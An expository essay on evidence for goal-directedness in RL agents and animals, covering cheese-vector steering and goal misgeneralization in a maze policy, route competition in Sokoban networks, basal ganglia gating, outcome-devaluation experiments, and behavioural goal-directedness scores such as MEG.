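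In the bidding formula, editing channel 55 changes which outcome the network expects an action to lead to, but not how much any shard supports that outcome. The edit can still be evidence about wanting. If the mouse wants the cheese, changing where it represents the cheese as being should redirect it, and it should find its own way to the new location. A memorised route or a fixed bias towards "up" and "right" would not respond in this way.

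Other explanations lead to the same prediction. The early diamond robot, which simply approached any diamond it detected, would also change course if someone edited its representation of where the diamond was. An edit that changed whether the mouse approached or avoided the represented location, without changing the location itself, would be better evidence, but neither of the two vectors clearly does this.

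The cheese is also visible throughout, so the channels may represent only its current location, not the state of having reached it. Later layers do encode more than the cheese's location. *Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze solving policy* compared two mazes that differed by one piece of wall, so the path to the cheese led up in the first and right in the second. In the last convolutional layer, channel 121's activations summed to 36.7 in the first maze and 1.9 in the second.

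So the network works out which way the route runs, unlike the robot stuck at the pane of glass. It might do this by predicting the results of its moves, or by recognising dead ends and open corridors directly from the picture.

### The pull towards the corner

The researchers identified circuits for the cheese but not for the corner, and the network may not represent the corner at all. The corner never moves, so the attraction could be a habit encoded in the weights, such as taking whichever path leads further up and to the right. Trim and Grayston (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, found that a maze network kept moving towards the top-right corner even without an explicit goal there.

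*Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze solving policy* offers some support for this reading, because the late channels it describes are tied to directions rather than places. When the cheese is in the top-right block and channel 121 has a high total activation, the way to the cheese is almost certainly up. When the cheese is elsewhere and the total is high, the mouse still goes up about 95% of the time, but up is usually the wrong way. Channel 73 shows the same pattern for "right". When it was highly active at the fork and the cheese was outside the block, the mouse went right in 98% of mazes, although that was the way to the cheese in only 33%.

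Setting channel 121 to zero confirmed that it affects the mouse's moves. In 1,000 mazes with the cheese in the bottom-right corner, the mouse found the cheese 52% of the time with the channel set to zero, compared with 40% normally. The channel's push towards an action had been keeping the mouse from the cheese in some of these mazes.

Still, a simple preference for moving up and right would leave the mouse stuck in the first dead end that led that way. The mouse gets through winding mazes, so its attraction to the top right must take account of the walls. The network could be aiming for the corner, or it could be rating paths by how far up and right they lead, and in most mazes the mouse would behave the same way. The mouse sometimes stops well short of the corner when it could have gone further, which is easier to explain if it has no definite destination.

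### What later work has changed

The cheese vector works on all the networks in the series that go out of their way to get cheese. The dedicated channels may be less typical. *How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target*, a summary of a master's thesis at the University of Cape Town, examines a smaller network trained on the game *Heist*, where the agent has to collect up to three coloured keys in a fixed order, and then a gem. The same channels responded to all four objects, at a level that depended on the object, and no channel was devoted to just one.

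In a maze without locks, this agent went for the blue key first in 93% of runs. Adding 4.8 to every activation in one layer made it go for the green key in 94%. Strongly negative activations marked the places it still had to visit, and faded as it collected each object. When the researchers set these activations to zero in part of the maze, the agent stayed out of that part, whichever object was there. The activations therefore seem to indicate, roughly, where the agent still has something to do. If so, an agent can pursue several outcomes without a separate circuit for each.

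According to the thesis, large edits may work through connections that the network doesn't ordinarily use. Many of its successful edits to single spots used values higher than 99.9% of those that normally occur. Setting channel 55 to +5.5 could have the same problem. Setting an activation to zero is less likely to, because zero is within the *Heist* network's normal range.

Another experiment comes closer to the edit that the mouse experiments lack. In *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (2025), an agent headed for the nearest region whose internal representation resembled that of its goal, even when a shorter path led straight to the goal. After the researchers altered this resemblance, the agent avoided the region, though it had not moved, and found other ways to the goal.

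It is also unclear whether a cheese channel detects cheese or only a feature of it, such as its colour. Ramanauskas and Şimşek, in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained over 1,000 agents on simplified mazes and concluded that they learned to detect the goal object through a single, arbitrary colour channel of the image. Channel 55 might likewise respond to a patch of a certain colour. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, found that shape usually mattered more than colour in their mazes, so which feature a network uses to detect its goal probably depends on the details of its training.

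Brown and Young trained 108 agents to seek one object, or first one object and then another, and tested them on 276 pairs of objects. The agents' choices were surprisingly consistent, although nothing in training required this. For each agent, a single score per object correctly predicted which of two objects the agent would reach more often in about 90% of the pairs held back for testing. Preferences from the first stage of training also persisted through the second.

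The order of learning may help to explain the mouse's divided behaviour. *Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze solving policy* offers the "wild guess" that the mouse first learned to go to the corner and only then began to learn about cheese, and that training stopped before the older tendency had gone. Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Reinforcement Learning Agents with Susceptibilities*, found a similar order in smaller agents. The cheese was in the top-left corner in 40% of their mazes and at a random location in the rest. They measured how each part of the network responded when training gave slightly more weight to a particular starting position. Early on, the positions that mattered were mainly those from which the cheese lay up, left or both, as it always does when it is in that corner. Positions with the cheese in other directions became important later.

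The network kept changing internally even after its behaviour had mostly settled. Editing the agent's activations was also less effective, on average, at steering it away from the directions that this method picked out. An agent's history may therefore affect both where it goes and how easily it can be redirected.

All of these agents are small, and one critic thought the original maze network was too weak to reveal much about how capable agents make decisions. He or she expected an agent with a learned world model to reach the cheese much more reliably. Turner replied that the network had more capacity than it needed, because a version with a quarter as many channels per layer had also learned the task, but agreed that searching through plans is awkward for this type of network.

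Retargeting is not always possible in agents that do plan. *Can we change the goals of a toy RL agent* notes that it isn't feasible in the environment of a well-studied network that plans its moves in the puzzle game *Sokoban*. It also doesn't carry over easily to language models. Arghal and colleagues replaced GPT-OSS-20B's activations, one layer at a time, with activations from grids where the agent or the goal was somewhere else. The model did not change its move in any of 456 runs.

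## How competing actions are suppressed

In the maze network, subtracting the cheese vector moved most of the lost probability to the path towards the corner. This result does not show whether the cheese circuits had been suppressing the corner path or only outscoring it. Support for one action can suppress its rivals in at least three ways. Under normalisation, the actions share a fixed total, so each gains only what the others lose. Under direct inhibition, support for one action also lowers the scores of particular rivals. Under gating, a gate blocks every action by default and lets one through once it has won the competition.

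### Telling inhibition from normalisation

Suppose the mouse can go left, go right or stay, with logits of 0, 1 and 0. A circuit then adds 2 to the logit for left. In one version it does nothing else, and in another it also takes 1.5 off the logit for right. Softmax gives these probabilities:

| | Left | Right | Stay | Right ÷ stay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.21 | 0.58 | 0.21 | 2.7 |
| Bid of 2 for left | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 | 2.7 |
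| The same bid, with inhibition of 1.5 on right | 0.82 | 0.07 | 0.11 | 0.6 |

Right becomes less likely in both versions. With the bid alone, however, right stays 2.7 times as likely as staying put, because the ratio of two softmax probabilities depends only on their own logits:

$$\frac{P(\text{right})}{P(\text{stay})} = e^{z_{\text{right}} - z_{\text{stay}}}$$

The logit for left affects the probabilities of right and stay only through the total that softmax divides by, and that total cancels out of their ratio. So a circuit that only supports left can't change this ratio. If the ratio does change, the circuit must also be acting on right or stay. Here the exponent falls from 1 to −0.5, and this drop equals the inhibition of 1.5.

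A changed ratio is evidence of inhibition but not proof, because adding the same amount to every logit leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged. Taking 1.5 off right therefore gives the same probabilities as adding 1.5 to both left and stay. Inhibition can also leave the ratio unchanged. Taking 1.5 off both right and stay, for example, would look like a bid of 3.5 for left. The ratios being compared must also come from a single situation, since averages over many mazes can shift even if no maze involves inhibition.

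Normalisation alone could explain the cheese vector result, since the corner path already had support. Finding out more requires looking at the connections between the parts of a network that support different actions.

### Routes in a Sokoban player

Researchers have traced such connections in most detail in networks that play *Sokoban*, a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The training levels have four boxes and four targets in an area of 8 by 8 squares. The player can't pull a box, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable.

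In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a network that learned the game by reinforcement learning, without a built-in model of the rules. Unlike the maze network, it has a memory, and it runs through its layers three times before each move. They trained probes to predict, for each square, whether the agent would later push a box off it and in which direction. Together, the predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets.

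Some of these routes changed before the agent moved. In one set of levels, a box stands next to a target at the mouth of a corridor, and another box waits at the far end. The agent at first planned to push the near box straight onto the target, which would have blocked the corridor permanently. But when the researchers made it stand still for a few steps, a route grew backwards from the far end of the corridor until it reached the target, and the plan to block the way disappeared. With corridors of 14 squares, the agent needed three of these idle steps to solve at least half of the levels.

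Bush and colleagues also tried to steer the agent onto a longer route than it would normally take. They edited its activations to mark the start of the long route with the direction they wanted and the squares of the short route with "never". Depending on the layer, this worked in 90–99% of levels where the agent had to choose its own path, compared with about 30% for random edits of similar size. Where it had to choose a route for a box, the edits worked in 56–81% of levels. Without the "never" marks, the success rate dropped, especially for the agent's own path, so supporting the long route was often not enough to suppress the short one.

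### Path channels

Bush and colleagues showed that the network contains routes and uses them, but not how it selects one route over another. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) examined a network of the same design and found that they could read its plans without probes. They classified 59 of its 96 channels as path channels. For instance, a high value at a square in a "box-right" channel means that when a box is on that square, the agent will push it right.

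To test this classification, they erased what a group of channels had stored from earlier steps and let the network recompute those channels from its current input. Erasing the 59 path channels this way cut the share of levels solved by 57.6%, while erasing the other 37 channels cut it by 10.5%. The larger number of path channels doesn't fully explain the difference, because erasing a random 37 of them still cut the solve rate by 41.3%.

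They also edited channels to make the agent take a different action from the one it was about to take, and counted how often this worked over 10,000 moves:

| What they edited | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Next-action channels, active across the whole board | 99.7% |
| Next-action channels, active at the agent's square | 98.9% |
| Box- and agent-movement channels | 88.1% |
| Box-movement channels only | 86.3% |
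| Agent-movement channels only | 53.2% |
| Directions found by earlier probes, box movement | 82.5% |
| Directions found by earlier probes, agent movement | 20.7% |

The next-action channels score highest because they come just before the output. They belong to the 37 non-path channels, and erasing their stored values did little harm because these channels mostly hold short-term information. The agent-movement channels score lower because they matter only when the agent isn't pushing a box, and the researchers also tested them at other moments.

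A plan starts as a few active squares beside each box and each target. The connections between path channels then extend it one square at a time. In the box-right channels, activation spreads rightwards from a box and leftwards from a target, and the route is complete when the two segments meet. The connections that let a route turn a corner are weaker, so a route tends to run straight until something stops it. Since these connections encode where a push takes a box, Taufeeque and colleagues consider them part of a learned transition model, a world model in the fuller sense that includes the effects of actions.

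### Pruning a route that fails

Walls and other obstacles put negative values into the path channels. The connections that extend a route also carry these negative values back along it, erasing the route's last few steps.

Taufeeque and colleagues traced this in a large level where a route growing back from a target reached a junction. The route could continue up or turn left, and it went up because straight connections are stronger. It hit a wall, turned, and hit another wall. The negative value at the second wall then spread back along the route and weakened the upward branch at the junction. This let the left branch grow until it met the segment coming from the box. When the researchers forced the values at the wall to be positive, the network instead planned to push the box through the wall.

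Taufeeque and colleagues repeated the edit in 512 levels, at moments when part of a plan lost more than half of its activation in one step, just after the activation at a neighbouring square had turned negative. Making the negative value positive prevented the loss in 85.1% of cases for channels that hold moves far in the future and in 48.9% for channels that hold imminent ones. They attribute the gap to other uses of negative values in the short-term channels, including direct inhibition between rival routes.

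### Winner takes all

Suppose a box can reach its target by two equally long routes: down and then right, or right and then down. At the box's square, the "down" and "right" channels start with similar values. The connections between them are negative, so each weakens the other. Once the value of "down" is slightly higher, it weakens "right" more than "right" weakens it, and the gap grows until, within two steps, only one route is left.

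Taufeeque and colleagues tested this by setting the connections between the "down" and "right" channels to zero. Both routes then stayed active. This is better evidence of direct inhibition than a changed ratio of probabilities, because it identifies the connections responsible and shows what happens without them. (Researchers have also found inhibition between competing options in language models.)

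The inhibition does not erase plans for later actions. If one box has to cross a square to the right and another has to cross it downwards later, the later push stays in a long-term channel, which is not part of the competition. The short-term "right" channel keeps the short-term "down" channel inactive until the agent has pushed the first box to the right. Then the inhibition stops, and the "down" channel becomes active. Here, direct inhibition acts as a gate, holding back a planned action until its turn comes.

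The winner-takes-all connections were close to zero for the first 10 million training steps and had the full pattern by 19 million, less than 1% of the way through training. Most of the networks trained from other random starting weights developed the same pattern.

Once an agent has settled on a route, it may be hard to get it to switch. When Bush and colleagues blocked their agent's planned route with a wall partway through a level, it switched to a detour. When they removed a wall to open a shorter route, it sometimes kept to the longer one. They suggest the agent treats some routes as finished. Inhibition of other routes by the established one would have the same effect.

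### What decides the contest

The winning route is sometimes the worse one. Taufeeque and colleagues started the network with two nearly complete routes from a box to a target, one 13 squares long and the other 7, each missing two squares. The network chose the longer route because its activation was stronger when it arrived. With three squares missing from the long route and two from the short one, the network chose the short one. It usually takes short routes because they are complete sooner, not because it compares lengths. But the network lost 0.1 points for every step in training, so an agent that scored its plans by expected reward would have preferred the shorter route in both cases.

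Taufeeque and colleagues nevertheless present the network as a learned optimizer in the sense Hubinger and colleagues introduced. They regard the path channels' activations as similar to a value function, which rates actions by how good their consequences are. Targets contribute positive values and obstacles negative ones, and the network acts on the route with the highest activation. This fits the second and third parts of the claim about wanting quite well, because something pushes for routes that end at a target and this push suppresses other routes. But the competing routes here are different ways of getting a box onto a target, whereas in the maze network the competition was between destinations. The Sokoban results show how a network can choose one way of reaching a goal, but not whether competition between goals would work the same way.

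Taufeeque and colleagues can't yet explain how the agent decides which box to work on, and moving the agent by one square or slightly changing an obstacle can change the chosen plan for no apparent reason. They studied only one network design and one game, so other networks may choose between competing plans differently.

### A gate in the brain

An animal may be hungry and thirsty and have just noticed a predator, but it can't use the same muscles to respond to all three at once. Redgrave, Prescott and Gurney (1999), in *The basal ganglia*, call this a selection problem, describe the brain systems involved as "bidding" to use those muscles, and consider several solutions.

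If every system inhibits every other, as in the Sokoban network, then $n$ systems need $n(n-1)$ connections. That is 90 for 10 systems and 9,900 for 100. With a central switch, each system needs one connection to the switch and one back, so 10 systems need 20 connections and 100 need 200. Adding an eleventh system takes 20 new connections without a switch and 2 with one. Long connections use a lot of a brain's resources, so Redgrave and colleagues expected evolution to favour a switch wherever the competing systems are far apart.

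One proposal is that the basal ganglia, a group of structures beneath the cortex, are the switch that selects between competing actions. In *Making decisions in the dark basement of the brain*, Humphries and Gurney look back on the computational model that grew out of this proposal. The output neurons of the basal ganglia fire constantly, at around 60 spikes a second in primates, and inhibit every neuron they reach. To select an action, the basal ganglia stop inhibiting the neurons that produce it, a process called disinhibition.

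Each action in the model has its own channel and a salience, which indicates how urgent it is. Two signals reach each channel's output neurons. One comes from the striatum, inhibits only the output neurons of its own channel, and grows with that action's salience. The other comes from the subthalamic nucleus, excites the output neurons of all channels, and grows with the salience of all the actions together. *Simulated Dopamine Modulation of a Neurorobotic Model of the Basal Ganglia* turns the resulting output into a gate that multiplies the signal for the action:

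$$e_i = 1 - \frac{y_i}{c}$$

Here $y_i$ is the output on channel $i$, and $c$ is the output when no action has any salience. The model keeps $e_i$ between 0 (shut) and 1 (fully open).

Some made-up numbers illustrate how this suppresses rivals. Let each action's output start at 60, rise by 30 times the total salience of all the actions, and fall by 80 times the action's own salience. An action with a salience of 0.3 and no rivals has an output of 45, so its gate opens a quarter of the way. If a rival then appears with a salience of 0.8, the rival's output drops to 29 and its gate opens about halfway. The weaker action's output rises to 69, which shuts its gate even though its salience hasn't changed.

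With these numbers, five rivals at 0.3 would shut out even the action at 0.8, because the total salience would push that action's output to 65. A feedback loop in the model prevents this. The subthalamic nucleus excites another part of the basal ganglia, the globus pallidus, which inhibits the subthalamic nucleus in return, so the general excitation doesn't keep growing with the number of competitors.

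A gate also differs from softmax in that it can block every option. Softmax probabilities always sum to one, so some option must be chosen, even if that option is to stay still. Redgrave and colleagues report that when the basal ganglia fail to lift their inhibition, animals have great difficulty starting any movement, and only very striking stimuli get them to move.

The opposite failure is better evidence that the gate suppresses actions. Some experimenters used drugs to silence the basal ganglia's output neurons in rats, or to block their effect on the superior colliculus, a part of the brainstem that turns the head and eyes. The rats then seemed unable to resist turning towards anything that touched their whiskers and biting it if they could. They also didn't get used to repeated touches. Evidently the basal ganglia normally hold back a brainstem circuit that can already produce turning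 and biting.

The role of these output neurons in releasing wanted movements is well established, but according to *Contribution of glutamatergic projections to neurons*, their role in suppressing *unwanted* ones had remained unclear, particularly in primates. There may also be more than one gate. *Modeling Saccadic Action Selection* describes some neurons that release eye movements to one location and others that hold back all eye movements at once. Humphries and Gurney say they knew from the start that their model was flawed, and that the test was whether it was useful. Researchers have since found, for example, that the globus pallidus contains at least two distinct populations of neurons, while the model has one.

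### Competition among possible movements

Redgrave and colleagues thought that some selection happens outside the basal ganglia. Cisek and Kalaska place much of it in the parts of the cortex that plan movements. According to their affordance competition hypothesis, the brain prepares several of the actions that its surroundings make possible, and these compete during preparation. As *Repetition effects in action planning reflect effector- but not hemisphere-specific coding* describes the hypothesis, activity builds up for each action until one reaches a threshold. Activity for that action then increases further, while the others are inhibited.

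In *Pluralistic Attitude-Explanation and the Mechanisms of Intentional Action*, Burnston contrasts this with a view common among philosophers. On that view, someone who sees a bag of almonds and a jug of water forms beliefs about them, checks these against a desire to eat or drink, and forms an intention, which the motor system carries out. If Cisek and Kalaska are right, seeing the almonds and the water already prepares the movements for both, and hunger gives the movement toward the almonds an advantage. Hunger would then influence the competition directly, much as a shard's activation does in the bidding formula, and no separate decision-maker would have to read the result.

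Burnston cites recordings from monkeys in support. When a monkey has two possible targets and does not yet know which is correct, neurons in its premotor cortex signal both movements, and the strength of each signal depends on the reward for that movement. In other experiments, people had to start reaching before they knew which of several targets was correct, and they set off towards the average position of the targets. Burnston takes this to mean that they had prepared a movement to each target. The monkey recordings are stronger evidence, because someone who doesn't know which target is correct could also sensibly plan a single movement towards the middle.

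Competition should also slow people down. In *Computational mechanism underlying switching of motor actions*, people took longer to start reaching and were better at stopping themselves when they had two targets to choose between than when they had only one. The study's explanation is that competition weakens the activity behind both movements, leaving each further from the threshold for starting. But a slow start makes stopping easier whatever causes the delay, so the two findings are not entirely independent.

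### Stimulating value cells

Experiments on monkeys have directly changed the advantages that competing movements have over one another. In the orbitofrontal cortex, a region behind the forehead and above the eyes, some neurons fire in proportion to the value of one particular offer, such as an amount of a certain juice. *Orbitofrontal cortex contributes to the comparison of values underlying economic choices* calls these offer value cells, and they encode the inputs to the decision. Other cells in the region encode its outcome, either which juice the monkey chose or how valuable the chosen offer was.

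In *Values encoded in orbitofrontal cortex are causally related to economic choices* (2020), researchers electrically stimulated the orbitofrontal cortex while monkeys chose between offers. A low current raised the value of individual offers, and the monkeys' choices shifted accordingly. A high current disrupted how the monkeys valued and compared the offers, which made their choices more variable.

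Softmax can illustrate the difference. If apple juice has a value of 2 and grape juice a value of 1, the monkey picks apple 73% of the time. Raising the value of grape juice to 2 makes the choice even. If the values stay the same but only half of the difference between them affects the choice, the monkey picks apple 62% of the time. Weakening the effect of the difference pulls choices towards 50%, whichever juice has the higher value, while a change in value favours one particular juice.

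The low-current result provides a kind of evidence that the maze experiments lacked. The current apparently changed how much an offer counted without changing the offers themselves, whereas editing channel 55 changed where the mouse went by changing where the network represented the cheese.

*Orbitofrontal cortex contributes to the comparison of values underlying economic choices* reports that weak stimulation can disrupt the comparison of values without altering the values of the offers. The push for each outcome can therefore stay intact while the competition between them is disrupted, which is a reason to treat the two as separate parts of the claim about wanting. The experiments show that the orbitofrontal cortex takes part in the comparison, but they don't show whether its cells inhibit one another, because electrical stimulation affects many cells at once.

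*Flexible control of representational dynamics in a disinhibition-based model of decision-making* describes one possible mechanism. A circuit first represents the values of all the options at the same time. A broad release from inhibition then switches it into a winner-takes-all state, whereas the basal ganglia release one chosen action. The same cells could thus represent the values of competing options and then select one of them.

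These value signals also respond to changes in what the animal needs. Pastor-Bernier, Stasiak and Schultz (2021), in *Reward-specific satiety affects subjective value signals in orbitofrontal cortex*, had monkeys choose between bundles of two rewards. As the monkeys consumed more, some rewards lost value faster than others, and the monkeys' choices shifted to match. The responses of orbitofrontal neurons changed in the same way.

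### Reflexes compete too

None of the three kinds of suppression requires an agent that wants anything. The responses that took over when drugs opened the rats' gate were close to reflexes. A touch on the whiskers led to a turn and a bite. In a normal rat, these responses compete with everything else the animal might do, and the basal ganglia usually hold them back.

Simpler systems support the same point. In Brooks's robots, higher layers can override lower ones according to a fixed order of priority, though nothing in the robot represents a goal. Redgrave and colleagues also mention invertebrates in which one small circuit produces several patterns of behaviour. A slight change in input switches the circuit from one pattern to another, and biologists can't identify a part of the circuit that selects the pattern.

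At the lowest level of the brain theory in *The why, what, where, when and how of goal-directed choice* (Verschure, Pennartz and Pezzulo, 2014), inborn systems for needs such as safety and exploration each push for their own response, and a strict winner-takes-all step picks one. Verschure and colleagues call an action goal-directed only if the agent also knows what the action brings about and uses a representation of the desired outcome to select and regulate the action, and reflexes and habits compete without meeting either condition.

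Competition between actions is weak evidence of wanting. A rat that stops eating to flee may be responding to a shadow, or it may expect to reach its burrow. Either way, fleeing suppresses eating, so a recording of that suppression alone would not show which had happened.

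## Tests that use behaviour alone

Since the early 1980s, psychologists have had a practical behavioural test for questions such as whether a fleeing rat expects to reach its burrow. They lower the value of an outcome while the animal can't act to get it, and later see whether the animal still works for it.

### Making the food unpleasant

*Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation* (Adams and Dickinson, 1981) reported experiments that used a procedure called outcome devaluation. Hungry rats pressed a lever for one food and received another without having to do anything. The experimenters then put some of the rats off the food they had worked for by making them ill after they ate it. Other rats also became ill, but not after eating that food. When all the rats were later allowed to press the lever again, but received no food, those that now disliked the food they had worked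 for pressed less than the others.

The lever delivered nothing in the final test. If it had delivered the food, a rat could have pressed out of habit, tasted the unpleasant food and gradually stopped, without ever anticipating what pressing would bring.

A habit works differently. Shea, Krug and Tobler (2008), in *Conceptual representations in goal-directed decision making*, describe a habit system that stores a value for each type of action, based on a long history of reward, and keeps little information about which reward the action brings. Computer scientists call this kind of learning model-free, because it doesn't use a model of what leads to what. A simple version updates the stored value $Q$ of pressing after each press:

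$$Q \leftarrow Q + \eta\,(r - Q)$$

Here $r$ is the reward that followed and $\eta$ is the learning rate. Suppose the food is worth 1, $\eta$ is 0.1, and training has brought $Q$ to 1. The rat becomes ill when it isn't pressing, so nothing updates $Q$. In the final test each unrewarded press lowers $Q$, to 0.59 after five presses, but it falls just as fast in rats that still like the food. A purely model-free rat would therefore press as much as the comparison rats. A goal-directed rat multiplies the chance of getting food by what the food is worth *now*. *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes* simulates this kind of experiment with a food value that drops from 1 to −1, which makes the goal-directed value of pressing negative from the first press.

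Longer training can remove the effect. In a later experiment, rats that had earned food 100 times pressed less after devaluation, while rats that had earned it 500 times kept pressing as before. Researchers have since found the same pattern in human adults, although some experiments on rats contradict it. If the pattern holds, an action can start out goal-directed and become a habit. But persistent pressing is not conclusive evidence of a stored value. Some researchers think practice joins actions into a sequence that runs as a single unit, so a rat might choose the whole sequence for its outcome but not reconsider partway through.

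The illness might also just make rats less inclined to do anything. Experimenters can check this by giving an animal two rewards to work for. In *A Closer Look at the Effects of Repeated Cocaine Exposure*, rats that had eaten their fill of one reward pressed its lever less than the lever for the other, regardless of drug treatment. In *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice*, mice with limited training pressed less after 45 minutes of free access to the flavoured drink they had earned than after the same access to a different flavour.

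When the experiment uses only one lever, a simpler explanation can also account for the result. The lever may have become a signal for the food, so a rat that dislikes the food also avoids the lever. The rat would need to associate the food with the lever, but not with pressing it. Shea and colleagues count devaluation as evidence that animals represent the outcome and take its current value into account, but they rely on other experiments for evidence that animals know what their actions cause. In one early experiment, rats explored a maze with no food in it. After finding food there, they went straight to it on the next run, while rats that had not explored the maze beforehand needed several trials.

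### Giving the food away

Contingency degradation tests the link between action and outcome more directly. The experimenter leaves the food as attractive as ever but makes the action unnecessary. *Action-Outcome Knowledge Dissociates From Behavior in Obsessive-Compulsive Disorder Following Contingency Degradation* uses a standard measure of how much difference the action makes:

$$\Delta P = P(O \mid A) - P(O \mid \text{not } A)$$

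$O$ is the outcome and $A$ is the action. Suppose a rat has a 5% chance of food in any second in which it presses and no chance otherwise, so $\Delta P$ is 0.05. The experimenter then adds a 5% chance of free food in every second without a press. $\Delta P$ falls to zero, so a goal-directed rat should stop pressing. Pressing still produces food as often as before, so a habit that grows stronger whenever food follows a press should continue.

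The free food could also fill the animal up or distract it. *Controlling one's world* deals with this in marmosets by using two juices. The monkeys count as goal-directed if they respond less when the free juice is the one they are working for than when it is the other juice.

This test excludes fewer kinds of learner than devaluation does, because the animal receives free food while the experimenter is measuring its behaviour. A model-free learner that also stored a value for *not* pressing would eventually value both options equally and stop preferring to press. Failing the test is also ambiguous because, as the title of the study on obsessive-compulsive disorder indicates, people's behaviour can fail to reflect what they know about the effects of their actions.

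Neither test works on the maze-solving mouse as it stands. Its weights are fixed after training, and its only input is a picture of the maze, so nobody can tell it that the cheese is now poisonous or that it will get cheese whatever it does.

### Scoring how well a goal predicts behaviour

In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) propose a score that can be calculated without changing the value of any variable. They build on Dennett's idea that we may attribute goals to a system when doing so helps us predict it. The score, called maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), compares two predictions of an agent's actions. One is made by assuming that the agent pursues a given utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome, and the other is a random guess.

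An agent can pursue a goal without being perfect at it, so the researchers consider a whole range of imaginary agents. For a single decision, each chooses action $a$ in situation $s$ with probability

$$\pi_\beta(a \mid s) = \frac{e^{\beta\,\mathbb{E}[U \mid a, s]}}{\sum_b e^{\beta\,\mathbb{E}[U \mid b, s]}}$$

This is softmax again, applied to the expected utility of each action. The number $\beta$ determines how reliably the imaginary agent picks the better action. It chooses at random when $\beta$ is zero and almost always picks the best action when $\beta$ is large. Of all the policies that achieve a given expected utility, this one is the most random, so it builds in as few further assumptions as possible. The score uses whichever $\beta$ best predicts the real policy $\pi$:

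$$\mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi) = \max_\beta\; \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_t \left(\log \pi_\beta(a_t \mid s_t) - \log \frac{1}{|A|}\right)\right]$$

$|A|$ is the number of available actions, and the sum runs over the agent's decisions. (With several decisions, the expected utilities also have to take later choices into account.)

In MacDermott and colleagues' example, a mouse stands between two squares, and the cheese is equally likely to be on the left or the right. Getting the cheese has a utility of 1, and missing it has a utility of −1. A mouse that goes to the cheese 80% of the time scores 0.19 and a perfect one 0.69. The same formula gives scores for other mice:

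| The mouse's behaviour | MEG for getting the cheese |
|---|---|
| Always goes to the cheese | 0.69 |
| Goes to the cheese 80% of the time | 0.19 |
| Moves at random | 0 |
| Always goes left | 0 |
| Avoids the cheese 80% of the time | 0.19 |
| Always avoids the cheese | 0.69 |

The mouse that always goes left scores zero because it finds the cheese only half the time. If the cheese were always on the left, the same mouse would score 0.69. In the original example, MEG equals the mutual information between the cheese's location and the mouse's move, so, as before, a mouse that avoids the cheese scores the same as one that seeks it. MacDermott and colleagues note that making the score negative for agents that do worse than chance would change this.

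The test environment was a small grid where an agent has to reach a goal beside a cliff while the wind sometimes blows it off course. The agent's score fell as its moves became more random. It also fell as the goal region grew, because reaching a large goal is weaker evidence of trying. But when the score was based on whichever utility function best fitted the agent's behaviour, it stayed high even with a large goal region. The agent always went to the nearest part of the region, so it looked as if it wanted only those squares.

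The researchers describe MEG as a measure of the evidence that behaviour provides, and a low score might only mean that someone measured the wrong variables. A high score can also mean little. Any agent that never acts at random gets the maximum score for the goal of performing exactly the actions it performs, so scoring a language model on the goal of writing exactly the text it writes would not be informative.

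### No cheese, a stone and a black hole

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that no such score measures an objective property of an agent. They offer three odd cases in which pursuing a goal looks the same as acting at random:

- A mouse searches a maze that contains no cheese, so every strategy is equally good at getting cheese.
- A stone takes the place of the mouse and can't move, so its behaviour is the best it could manage.
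- A black hole takes the place of the cheese, and the mouse ends up in it whichever way it goes.

Rajcic and Søgaard conclude from the empty maze that the definition is too permissive, because it would make any agent goal-directed towards anything outside its influence. But MEG subtracts the accuracy of random guessing, and MacDermott and colleagues proved that the score is always zero for a utility that the agent's decisions can't affect. This covers the empty maze, and Rajcic and Søgaard grant that it may also cover the stone. They reply that zero is then the highest score any behaviour could get, so technically it doesn't show that the mouse *isn't* pursuing cheese. That is correct, but a measure of evidence should work this way, because a mouse that badly wants cheese and one that doesn't care may behave the same way in a maze without any.

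They consider the black hole harder because the mouse affects where it goes, but not how it ends up. Whether the theorem applies depends on how one draws the causal diagram. However it is drawn, the formula gives zero as long as the utility depends only on ending up in the black hole. Both moves then have the same expected utility, so every imaginary agent chooses at random, and none predicts the mouse better than chance. The score could be higher if the utility also depended on the route, but that would be a different goal.

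Their more serious objection is that goals can always be more specific. The mouse may want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or anything yellow, and it may want to eat it now or just to have it. If all the cheese it meets is yellow, "cheese" and "yellow thing" get the same score. An experimenter could put yellow soap in the maze, but there will always be another pair of goals that the experiment did not separate. This limits how precisely behaviour can identify a goal, but it doesn't make the answer subjective, because whether the mouse goes for the soap does not depend on the observer.

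Rajcic and Søgaard also describe two mice, each of which chooses its move in response to the other's. The causal diagram then contains a loop, which the measure does not allow. Methods from game theory can handle such cases, but the computation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. Rajcic and Søgaard recommend studying agents in realistic simulations instead of trying to score their goals.

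### Willingness and ability

A low MEG score can mean that an agent isn't trying or that it isn't very good at the task. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, try to separate the two by comparing an agent's performance with what it could have achieved by making full use of its abilities:

$$\mathrm{GD} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[R_{\text{actual}}] - \mathbb{E}[R_{\text{random}}]}{\mathbb{E}[R_{\text{able}}] - \mathbb{E}[R_{\text{random}}]}$$

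$R$ is the agent's result on the task. Suppose the task is to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. Random choices give 15 cm on average, and an agent with this model's abilities could reach 17 cm. If the model reaches 16 cm, it scores 0.5. A clumsy agent that does its best scores 1. For the stone, the numerator and denominator are both zero, so it has no score.

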